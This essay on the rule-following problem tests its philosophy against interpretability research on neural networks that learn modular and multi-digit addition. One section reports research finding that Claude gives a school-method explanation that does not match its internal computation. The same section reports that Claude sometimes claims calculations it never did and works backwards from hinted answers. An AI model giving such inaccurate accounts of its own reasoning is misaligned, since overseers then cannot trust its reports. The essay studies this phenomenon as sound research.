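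Lies are another difficulty for Ginsborg's view. Suppose a man sees what he takes to be a table and calls it an artwork to deceive a buyer. He uses "artwork" with its ordinary meaning, or the trick wouldn't work. Yet he isn't exercising a disposition to say "artwork" in response to artworks, and he doesn't regard the word as appropriate to what he sees. Reiland concludes that the view suits thinking, and activities such as continuing a series, better than speech, because speakers can misapply words on purpose.

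### What other people hold her to

For Robert Brandom, the difference lies in how people treat each other's words. When Mina says that a leaf is green, she commits herself to its being coloured and gives up the right to say that it is red all over. If someone asks how she knows, she is entitled to answer that she can see it. Her parents hold her to these commitments, and she learns to hold them to theirs. The parrot could squawk "green" and "red" at the same leaf without contradicting itself, because neither squawk commits it to anything.

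Someone might treat a parrot as though it had made a commitment, so it matters that Mina also keeps track of other people's commitments. This gives her something close to guidance. She can offer one statement as a reason for another, and withdraw the first when she has to give up the second.

Brandom describes all this in normative terms, without assuming that anybody's words already have a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reason to doubt that such a description can single out one meaning. The description starts with meaningless noises and adds facts about which noises commit or entitle people to make others. A sceptic can then ask which of many interpretations fits the resulting pattern. The teacher accepted the pupil's first 500 numerals, and her acceptance fits his formula as well as hers. She will reject 1004 when she sees it, but some numbers are so large that nobody will ever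 accept or reject an answer about them. To say that people are *really* committed to the sum even for those numbers, Brandom needs commitments that go beyond anyone's attitudes, and it is hard to see what determines them.

Kripke's "sceptical solution" also relies mainly on the community. Kripke concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands, and asks instead when we are entitled to say that someone means addition. Roughly, we may say so if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple sums, and if his wrong answers are not bizarre. Owen meets this standard because his procedure is recognisably ours with a step missing, while the pupil stops meeting it at 1004. Talking in this way is useful because we can then tell whom we can deal with, such as which grocers will give us five apples when we ask for five. The parrot agrees with us about the cards, but it can't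 use the word "green" in such dealings, for example to buy green apples.

People often take Kripke to mean that an answer is correct if the community would give it. That view fails for the same reasons as individual dispositionalism, since a community's members are all finite and can share a mistake. Kripke could not consistently hold it anyway, because his sceptical argument also rules out facts about a speaker's social life, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

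His actual proposal faces a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia develops from arguments by Boghossian and others. "Say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with ours" is itself a rule. The sceptic can suggest that we have been following a different rule, on which we say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours before the end of the century, and when they disagree with ours after that. If no fact settles what accords with a rule, no fact settles whether we are entitled to say that Jones means addition. The solution therefore depends on facts about what accords with a rule, which it was supposed to do without.

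Shaw adds that agreeing with someone seems to involve sharing a belief, so it looks circular to make agreement a condition for there being beliefs. He thinks Wittgenstein saw this problem and dealt with it plausibly, by treating agreement as one of a family of connected notions without privileging it over the rest. Neither he nor Kuusela reads Wittgenstein as saying that the community's agreement fixes how to follow a rule. Lane (2017), in *Excursus on Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, likewise reads the appeal to agreement as one of two voices in Wittgenstein's text that both fail. The other is that of a platonist, who holds that the meaning of "add 2" already contains every later step.

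### Training into a practice

John McDowell thinks these theories all try to solve a problem that arises only from the first premise of the regress, that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can determine which answers are right. He urges us to give up that premise. Wittgenstein mentions a signpost in §198. Someone brought up where people use signposts sees an arrow and turns right, without first seeing a piece of wood and then working out what it might mean.

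On this view, Mina's training has brought her into a custom, and the parrot's has not. Both learned from rewards and repetition, so the word "training" alone doesn't distinguish them. McDowell and others who take this approach describe Mina's lessons as an introduction to the practice of using words correctly, and they deny that anyone could replace this description with one that mentions only noises and rewards. *Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game* (2024) attributes a similar position to Wittgenstein. It argues that speaking a language is following rules and not merely acting in accord with them, but that there is no prospect of explaining what following is without going in a circle.

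The obvious objection is that saying Mina has learned to follow a rule doesn't explain what distinguishes her from the parrot. Barry Stroud replies that nobody could give the objector what they want, which is a set of facts that we could recognise without already understanding any language, and from which we could then work out what it is correct to say.

But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the sceptic can drop the idea that something in Ruth's mind instructs her and still ask what makes 1002 correct after 1000. Dismissing that question as confused seems to assume that an answer would have to be reductive. The pupil makes the question more pressing, because he sat through the same lessons as everyone else and learned something different.

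Claudine Verheggen agrees with McDowell that meaning has no reductive explanation, but thinks philosophers can still discover what it requires. She develops an argument by Donald Davidson about two people who respond to each other and to the same object. Suppose Mina calls a cup green and her father calls it blue. To treat this as a disagreement, she has to understand that one of them could be wrong about the cup. A parrot that says "green" and gets no nut has failed to get a reward, but it doesn't understand that it could be wrong. Verheggen holds that people acquire this understanding only by talking with someone else about a world they share, though they need not mean the same things by their words.

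This is more informative than saying that Mina has joined a practice. It also fits Owen's puzzlement about the marbles. But Verheggen holds that Mina must already be committed to some standard of correctness to take part in such an exchange, which is why Verheggen thinks a reduction is impossible.

### The step from the rule to the case

So far, the difficulty has been to say what gives a rule its content. In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian argues that another difficulty remains even if we take that content for granted. He starts from §219, where Wittgenstein imagines a rule whose meaning traces out every step in advance and then asks, "how would it help?"

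Suppose a woman freely adopts the rule of answering every email on receipt. If her acceptance of the rule is a general intention, she has to apply it to the email in front of her:

- *Intention*: if I have just received an email, answer it.
- *Premise*: I have just received this email.
- *Conclusion*: answer it.

She has made an inference. But Boghossian thinks inferring is itself a clear example of following a rule, in this case the rule that from "if *C*, do *A*" and *C* one may conclude "do *A*". If accepting that rule is also a general intention, she needs a second inference to apply it to the first, a third to apply it to the second, and so on without end, so she could never get as far as answering her email.

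Lewis Carroll told a similar story in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows from them. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for another. Carroll's puzzle is about what justifies an inference, while Boghossian's is about how anyone can make one, and it arises equally for people who reason badly.

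He sets out the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. Following a rule is acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule is being in a mental state with a general content, such as an intention.
4. Acting on such a state in particular circumstances requires an inference about what it calls for.
5. Inferring is following a rule.

Dispositionalists would reject the third claim, which gives their view a real advantage. A glass doesn't infer that it should break, and a computer's processor carries out an instruction without reading another one that tells it how. If accepting a rule were a disposition, Ruth could go from "add 2" to 1002 in the same direct way. Boghossian admits the attraction but thinks the finitude and error objections rule out dispositionalism, along with his own objection that a disposition can't explain and rationalise itself.

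Moving the inference from Ruth's conscious mind into her brain doesn't help. If a brain state represents the rule, something has to work out what the rule calls for, and the regress starts again. If it doesn't represent the rule, it is just another disposition. Nobody expects a brain state to make its own outputs rational, so the objection that it can't do so no longer applies, but the objections from finitude and error still do.

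Giving up the first claim also seems impossible, since we would be using a deductive argument to reject deductive reasoning. Boghossian calls the result an antinomy, because we must make sense of rule-following and apparently cannot. The only way out he sees is to reject the fourth claim and accept as a basic fact that a general rule can be someone's reason for a particular act without any inference in between. In 2012 he was not sure that this makes sense.

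Wright reached a related conclusion in 2007 by examining the premise instead of the inference. When a chess player considers castling, she can see that her king and rook have not moved, and that the squares between them are empty, without using the rule for castling. But to apply the rule "if something is green, call it 'green'", Mina must first judge that the leaf is green. If she gains the ability to make such judgements by following the rule, she can't make this one beforehand. If she could make it all along, then she had the concept before she had the word, and learning to speak only meant attaching labels to thoughts.

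Wittgenstein begins the *Investigations* by criticising a similar picture, which he finds in Augustine. Wright thinks the criticism succeeds, and infers that in the most basic cases "we do not really follow—are not really guided by—anything". If he is right, guidance doesn't distinguish Mina from the parrot when she calls a leaf green, and she is guided only when she follows rules, like the one for castling, that she can apply using concepts she already has.

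A less drastic response is to accept a modest version of Augustine's picture. Infants and many animals see colours without being able to speak, and on Reiland's view such basic representation needs no guidance. Mina could then already perceive colours at her first lesson in colour words. This makes the minor premise available, but basic representation still has to be explained in some other way, perhaps by the theories of function discussed with the hoverfly.

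### Miller's blind rule-follower

Alexander Miller thinks that Boghossian's and Wright's arguments both repeat the mistake behind the regress of interpretations, which is to assume that something must come between accepting a rule and applying it. For Boghossian it is a further rule of inference, and for Wright it is the application of a prior concept. Miller reads the end of §219 ("When I obey a rule, I do not choose. I obey the rule blindly") as denying that anything must come between them. On this reading, Ruth's acceptance of "add 2" leads her to write 1002 without the help of another rule, and her training in a practice of following such rules makes this possible.

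Reiland objects that this turns rule-following into a merely causal process. Miller had answered in 2015 that the worry is about causes that lead to the right result by a fluke, and that the appeal to custom and training excludes those. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory. When the woman moves from her intention and the arrival of the email to the thought that she should answer it, she takes the intention and the email's arrival to *support* that thought. The parrot shows that a cause can be regular without supporting anything, since its training also leads it reliably from a green card to the word "green".

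Miller's 2024 book, *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning*, holds that to understand "+" is to intend to use it in accordance with a particular standard. The parrot lacks an intention of this kind. On this account, it is a basic fact about Ruth that her intention concerns addition and not quaddition. Training normally produces such intentions because, as a general fact of nature, human beings react to it in similar ways, but the pupil does not.

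Boghossian and José Zalabardo reviewed the book in 2025, and by November 2026 the *Nordic Wittgenstein Review* was preparing a symposium on it with Jason Bridges, Andrea Guardo and Peter Hanks. *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning*, Boghossian's review, begins from the same model of rule-following he had used in 2012. Olivia Sultanescu, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry with Miller, has proposed a different answer to Wright's problem that does not use training or custom.

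Miller and Boghossian both reject dispositionalism, and Miller adopts the solution that Boghossian considered in 2012. They disagree about whether it makes sense to say that a general rule is someone's reason when she has drawn no inference from it. Ordinary explanations favour Miller. If we ask Ruth why she wrote 1002, she says that she is adding 2, and we would not think she had left out a step.

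Denying the fifth claim can also break the regress. Reiland finds something overintellectual in the idea that people consult a rule of inference every time they draw a conclusion, and Wright has considered the same option. The woman could then infer that she should answer her email without following any rule but her own. Anyone who denies the claim has to explain how an inference differs from one thought merely setting off another, which is much like explaining how Mina differs from the parrot.

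A dispositionalist can agree with Miller that Ruth gets from "add 2" to 1002 without a second rule, and can add that a state of her brain causes her to do so. Ruth's readiness to cite the rule and to cross out a mistake can be described as further dispositions of the same brain. But the pupil is just as ready to cite "add 2" in support of 1004. For Miller, the pupil is wrong because of what the order means, and we could not learn that from a description of either brain.

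## A small network trained to add on a clock face

Miller's claim about the pupil's brain is hard to check because nobody has a full description of a brain. But researchers have every number in a small artificial network, and they have worked out in detail how some of these networks add. If we could tell which rule a system has from complete knowledge of its mechanism, we should be able to do so for these networks.

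The network is trained to add modulo 113. Like the calculator's sums on its dial of 256 marks, these sums go round a clock, which has 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. Kripke's 68 + 57 therefore comes to 125 − 113 = 12. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums.

### Learning from part of the table

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, repeats this over several stages and ends with a score for each possible answer. Its output is the answer with the highest score. The weights start at random values. In training, a program compares the scores with the correct answers to a set of examples and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network. To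 learn how it gets its answers, researchers have to study the weights and the numbers that pass between the stages, and change some of them to see what happens, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the table, or about 3,830 sums. Its inputs were arbitrary symbols, one for each number, that didn't show the numbers' order. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered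 it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The jump depended on weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the penalty for wrong answers. Without this or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised beyond the training sums.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda and his colleagues found that the finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Take a circle on which each hour is 360/113, or about 3.19°. The sum 68 + 57 then goes as follows:

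1. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle. The angle for 68 is 216.6° and the angle for 57 is 181.6°.
2. It combines these using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. This gives the position at 398.2°, which is the same point on the circle as 38.2°.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 38.2°. A cosine is greatest when the angle is zero, and 12 lies at 38.2°, so 12 gets the highest score.

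The network never has to subtract 113, because turning past 360° does this automatically. But on this circle the neighbouring answers 11 and 13 score 0.998, while 12 scores 1. The network therefore uses five other circles, where the angle for one hour is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The answer 12 scores 1 on all five, while the score of any other answer varies from circle to circle. If the five scores are added with equal weight, 12 gets 5, while 11 and 13 get about −2.

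The researchers tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores sharply increased its error. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70%, so the parts their description left out were mostly noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found the same kind of mechanism in a two-layer network that adds modulo 59. When they ran the adding part on its own, it got 99.94% of the sums right. Their networks had to train on about a quarter of the table before they could answer the rest.

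### The same answers by another route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slightly different network can learn a different method. They call the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, 3 and 5 add up to 8, as do 2 and 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 4 o'clock. On a clock, 9 and 11 also add up to 8. Their midpoint lies towards 10 o'clock, directly opposite 4 but on the same line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer by averaging two positions and checking which line the result is on.

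The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 hours, which has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still gave weak scores. The network compensated by combining circles, which raised its accuracy from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three.

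This weakness also helped them tell the methods apart, because only the Pizza's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. They could move networks from one method to the other by changing the strength of attention, a component that can multiply inputs together. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, and about two-thirds of the one-layer networks did not arrange the numbers in a circle.

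Quine held that if two grammars allow the same sentences, nothing makes one rather than the other Leila's. The Clock and the Pizza also give the same answers, but experiments can show which one a network uses. It is less clear how finely we should distinguish methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies to Zhong and colleagues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the apparently different solutions. Both can be right, because networks can share an abstract algorithm but carry out its steps differently.

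### A wrong entry

The finitude objection does not apply here, because no sum in the table is too large for the network and we can check all 12,769. If the network gets every one right, its dispositions fit addition modulo 113 and no other function on those inputs. This rules out any version of quus that gives a different answer for a sum in the table.

The error objection does not lapse. Suppose that 68 + 57 is not among the training sums and that the network, after 1,400 passes, answers 40. It has memorised its training sums by then and gets most of the others wrong. We could say any of the following:

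- It adds modulo 113, very badly.
- It correctly computes some other function, for which 40 is the right entry.
- It has learned a list of 3,830 answers, and its answers to other sums are neither right nor wrong by any rule it has.

The simple dispositional theory implies the second description. Warren's version seems to imply it too, since the network gives 40 every time and nothing is interfering with it. The third description seems the most natural to me, because it is how we would describe a child who had learned part of a multiplication table by heart and guessed the rest. But the network produces 40 by the same process as its memorised answers. Those answers count as items on the list, and 40 as a guess, because only the memorised answers were in the training set, which is a fact about the network's past.

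Its next 8,000 passes are more puzzling. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error on the training sums both with the five frequencies removed and with only those frequencies kept. The first error rose and the second began to fall long before the network did any better on new sums. The researchers concluded that the adding circuit was forming while the network still relied partly on memorised answers, and that performance on new sums jumped when weight decay removed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised and general solutions as competing, with noise from the memorised one spoiling the results of the general one.

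After 9,000 passes, the network contains a circuit for adding, but the part that memorised answers outweighs it. We lacked this sort of evidence in Owen's case. We could call the memorised part a mask and say that the network was already disposed to answer 12. Yet Handfield and Bird's privileging problem returns, because we could equally call the adding circuit interference with the memorised part. The researchers had good reason to focus on the adding circuit because they knew the five frequencies from the finished network. If training had stopped at 9,000 passes, they would not have had that reason.

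### Where a standard could come from

The experimenters wanted sums modulo 113, so 40 is wrong by their standard at every stage. As with the calculator, this account is not reductive. It also makes the work on the mechanism irrelevant, since 40 would be just as wrong whatever had produced it.

Training might supply a standard without relying on anyone's intentions. Beckmann and Queloz endorse an argument by Mollo and Millière (2025) that training is a form of selection and so gives functions to a network's internal states, much as natural selection gave one to the hoverfly's turning mechanism. The argument works well for the finished network. Its circuit survived training because it added angles. Restricting that function to the training sums would not help explain why the circuit survived, just as the exception in Millikan's quoverfly rule explains nothing about the hoverfly's mechanism.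 The circuit's function therefore extends to 68 + 57 even if the training never included that sum.

After 1,400 passes, by contrast, answering 40 to 68 + 57 does not conflict with any function of the memorising parts. Training had strengthened those parts because they helped with particular sums, and 68 + 57 was not one of them. On this view, the network acquired a standard for new sums partway through its training. I find that plausible, and it fits the description of the early network as having learned a list.

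It matters, though, whether the standard is what the circuit was selected for or what the training objective rewards. Suppose a typist had entered 13 instead of 12 for 68 + 57 in the training set. The objective would then penalise the network for answering 12. But the circuit was selected because adding angles worked on the other 3,800 or so sums, so by the standard of what it was selected for, 12 is still correct. Another drawback of using the objective as the standard is that it also rewards small weights. If the penalty for large weights were heavy enough, the best-scoring network would get some sums wrong, and nobody would call those answers correct for that reason. We would have to count only the part of the objective concerned with answers, and the obvious reason for doing so is that the experimenters cared about the answers.

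A follower of Lewis might appeal to simplicity instead, since addition modulo 113 is far simpler than the jumbled table that fits the network after 1,400 passes. But if simplicity alone made addition the network's rule, the network would have had that rule before any part of it added. Weight decay does give simplicity a causal role that it lacked in Ruth's case, because it pushes the network towards a compact method. This helps to explain why the network came to add, but not why adding was correct.

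We could also look for a standard in the network's own structure. The finished network meets Davies's condition for tacit knowledge, and the memorising network presumably doesn't. But a network trained to give *a* + *b* + 1 could meet it too.

The structure also doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. Suppose we read every symbol as standing for twice its usual number, modulo 113. The symbol for 68 then means 23, the one for 57 means 1 and the one for 12 means 24. The network's answer to 68 + 57, which is 12, is still right under this reading, because 23 + 1 = 24. The same is true of every sum in the table, and of multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 112. The finished network therefore fits addition under 112 different readings of its symbols.

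A circuit that adds positions on a circle can be part of an adder or a multiplier, depending on which numbers the positions stand for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied networks that multiply modulo a prime number. These networks had looked disorderly because researchers had analysed them with mathematics suited to addition. An analysis suited to multiplication showed that they multiply by adding exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² (9 less seven) and 6 is 3³ (27 less three sevens). Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which equals 5 on this clock, as does 2 × 6 = 12.

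The network also has nothing like Owen's marbles. It does nothing with numbers except answer sums, and after training, a wrong answer has no effect on it.

### How many algorithms fit one network?

So far I have assumed that experiments can discover the algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build this from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

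They found 85 different parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms with a standard method, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal activity with activity from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which it could not, because a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations.

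Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so one might hope that the problem disappears in larger systems. The evidence from 2026 is mixed:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but that the different circuits computed identical functions.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits that were not interchangeable, and which ones turned up depended on reasonable choices by the analyst.
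- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) adds that some claims are much easier to establish than others. Researchers need only one example to show that a circuit of a given size is enough for a task, but they have to rule out every smaller circuit to show that the task needs one that large.

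Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers map the network's states to the algorithm's steps. If the mapping can be as complicated as we like, under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. This recalls Putnam's rock, except that here the mapping must also predict what happens when researchers swap internal states. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so it concerns how the network computes a function, not which function it computes.

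Besides the theorem, they reported experiments on language models with random weights. The task was to work out from a sentence who had received something, which these models could not do at all. They trained mappings that nevertheless made the models pass the test for an algorithm perfectly. But the mappings failed when the test used names that had not appeared in the mappings' training. Requiring a mapping to work on new cases therefore excludes some spurious fits.

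Many researchers allow only simple, linear mappings, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that these can mislead too. They imagine a language model with an added unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing. A linear mapping can link this unit to the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are". Swapping states through the mapping then makes it look as though the model uses "are" for women. They also find real cases of such false links in language models, including in two-digit addition, and conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

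The account of the modular network withstands these doubts better than most. Nanda and colleagues applied a standard mathematical transform to the weights, rather than training a mapping until it fitted, and found that a handful of frequencies stood out. Their formulas could then replace most of one layer's activity, which would be very unlikely to work if the network were not adding angles.

Besides, a rule can be followed using more than one algorithm. Ruth follows the same rule whether she adds by carrying or by counting on her fingers. Uncertainty about the algorithm matters more if we want to use the algorithm to separate a mechanism from what interferes with it, as we did after 9,000 passes. If several ways of dividing a network pass every test, a dispositionalist needs a further reason to say which part is the network's grasp of addition.

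### Principled understanding

Beckmann and Queloz draw a positive conclusion from the modular network. They hold that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of it in networks. At the lowest level, a network connects different appearances of one thing. At the next, it connects things into facts. At the highest, which they call principled understanding, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them.

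Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished network reaches this level. Philosophers commonly say that someone who understands a subject can bring many facts under one true principle and apply it to new cases. The network replaced thousands of separate answers with one procedure, which relies on true trigonometric identities and gives the right answers to sums outside its training. While it was memorising, it gave the same answers to the training sums, but without the procedure or the success on new sums. Beckmann and Queloz therefore reject the view that such systems can only match surface patterns in their training data.

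This is good evidence for understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, which concerns how a system organises what it has learned, but it does not supply the missing standard of correctness. A network trained to give *a* + *b* + 1 could reach the same level of understanding by using the same identities, and we would still need to know which table it was supposed to continue. Beckmann and Queloz therefore discuss correctness separately, and explain it through selection or assessment by other people.

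The network also has no reasons for its answers, so it does not follow a rule in the full sense, but it seems to follow one in the thinner sense that Boghossian allowed for calculators. Nobody programmed it to add. It received examples, as Wittgenstein's pupil did, and the method it learned from them now explains its answers.

Evans would object that such a state is isolated from everything else, like Leila's state for "a". Exoo and colleagues' network is a little less limited. It also received problems in which letters stood for numbers, such as *b* = 17 followed by *b* + 19. It learned to look up the letters and pass their values to the same circuit that handled plain sums. The network used one state for two kinds of problem, although both were still addition.

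## A language model that adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Like the networks that add on a clock face, it learned from examples, and nobody wrote a rule for addition into it. But its examples were ordinary text, only a little of which concerned sums. It can also generate an explanation of how it got an answer, so we can compare that explanation with what researchers find inside it.

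### Two paths to 95

There are two obvious guesses about how such a model adds. It might have memorised the answers, or it might add the columns and carry, as children learn to do at school. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it does neither. The company's researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something a person can recognise, and traced how these features affect one another. For 36 + 59 they found two paths that run side by side:

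- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a total near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrives at a total ending in 5.

The estimate is 3 too low, but this doesn't matter, because the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

To test this account, the researchers interfered with one path at a time. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the size estimate stayed much the same but the model answered 98, as we would expect if the last-digit path had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have produced a number ending in 2, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support two separate paths more strongly than they support any exact description of how the model computes the last digit.

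The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no sum. In one example, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The right year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. Evans thought that Leila's state for "a" was cut off from the rest of what she thinks. The "6 plus 9" feature is much less isolated, since it contributes to tasks that have little in common except addition.

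Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions, and that some of what the researchers see may come from their tools rather than from the model.

### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it gave the school method: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. They also traced how it produced the answer 95 in that conversation, and found the same two paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to add without such hints.

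Claude's explanation is false as a report of how it got its answer, but it does justify the answer, because carrying is a sound method and gives 95. People sometimes offer such justifications too. Ruth may see at once that 99 + 99 is two short of 200, and still write out the columns if a pupil asks her why the answer is 198. She would be wrong to claim that she had used the columns herself, but right to say that she was adding. Claude's explanation likewise identifies the function correctly as addition but misdescribes the algorithm.

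The mismatch still matters to whether the model is guided by a rule. If Ruth follows a rule, the rule she cites is the reason she gave her answer. If the model would have produced the same explanation whatever was going on inside it, that explanation is no evidence that the rule it cites is the reason for its answer. A useful test would be to suppress the features for the 6 so that Claude answers 98, then ask for its explanation again. Adding column by column should give 95, so Claude would have to detect the conflict, as Owen does with his marbles, or write working that doesn't support its answer.

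The model's written working sometimes matches what happens inside it. Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, that matched the written steps. But when the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. We therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a written step played a part in the answer.

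### Helices, heuristics and months

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three smaller models whose inner workings are open to anyone. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right. The models represent each number as a position on a line, which shows its size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

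On the circle of ten, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of a hundred, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. This is the Clock method of the modular networks, with periods that suit decimal notation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first number in a sum and running GPT-J on the new sum. They then replaced the model's internal activity for the new number with the activity their helix formula predicts for the original one. This restored the original answer nearly as well as copying in the original activity did, so the model uses the information the helix describes. But they could not isolate the step in which GPT-J turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum. They suppose it relies on the same trigonometric identities as the modular networks.

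Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe some of the same models differently. They found that most of the important neurons, the single units that make up a network's layers, respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Many such neurons raise the score of 158, which ends up highest even though none of them picks out that number alone. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of what the model does with such problems. Nikankin and colleagues classed 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this sort. They counted a neuron if the heuristic covered more than 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly, or vice versa, so the fit was often loose.

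"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers. It also finds that these heuristics explain most of the models' success even early in training. The networks trained on modular addition, by contrast, first memorised answers and then switched to a general method.

The two descriptions conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 can be described both as a heuristic about last digits and as a wave that repeats every ten numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found both in the model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked a question such as which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as if this were an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months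 in a circle and might have been expected to get the answer by turning through it.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving the model's internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "six months after August", inserted into an unrelated sum, tended to make the model answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Activity from 6 + 8, inserted into a question about months, tended to make it answer "February". They also found 28 neurons in one layer that do much of the adding for sums, months, weekdays and hours alike. These neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, or at longer intervals. Switching off the 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

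### Whether heuristics can encode addition

A model with a bag of heuristics could have the rule for addition even though no single heuristic in the bag is that rule, because heuristics that are too weak individually to determine a sum can determine it together. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. So if Claude's size estimate were always within four of the true sum, and its last digit were always right, the two paths would together determine the sum every time. They would then jointly fit only addition, at least for the numbers they cover, although each path alone fits countless functions.

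The school method also consists of parts. As we saw with Ruth, it needs 200 cases for two digits and a carry, and nobody thinks that a person who has learned those cases is only using a bag of tricks. The school method differs from the heuristics because it reuses the same 200 cases in every column, whereas a feature for "about 92" doesn't help with numbers in the millions. The heuristics therefore encode addition over a range, and nothing in them corresponds to "repeat for every column".

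Longer numbers add a further difficulty because Llama-3.1-8B handles any number below 1,000 as a single unit but has to write longer ones in pieces. It writes these from left to right, while carries move from right to left, so it has to account for any carry before writing the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that language models do this by looking one digit ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 291, a model adds 1 and 2, then checks whether the next digits, 4 and 9, produce a carry. They add up to 13, so it writes 4, which is the correct first digit of 438.

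The method fails when the next two digits add up to exactly 9. In 147 + 255, the tens digits are 4 and 5, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units. Since 7 + 5 is 12, a 1 carries into the tens and another into the hundreds, giving 402. Looking only one digit ahead doesn't distinguish this sum from 142 + 255, which is 397.

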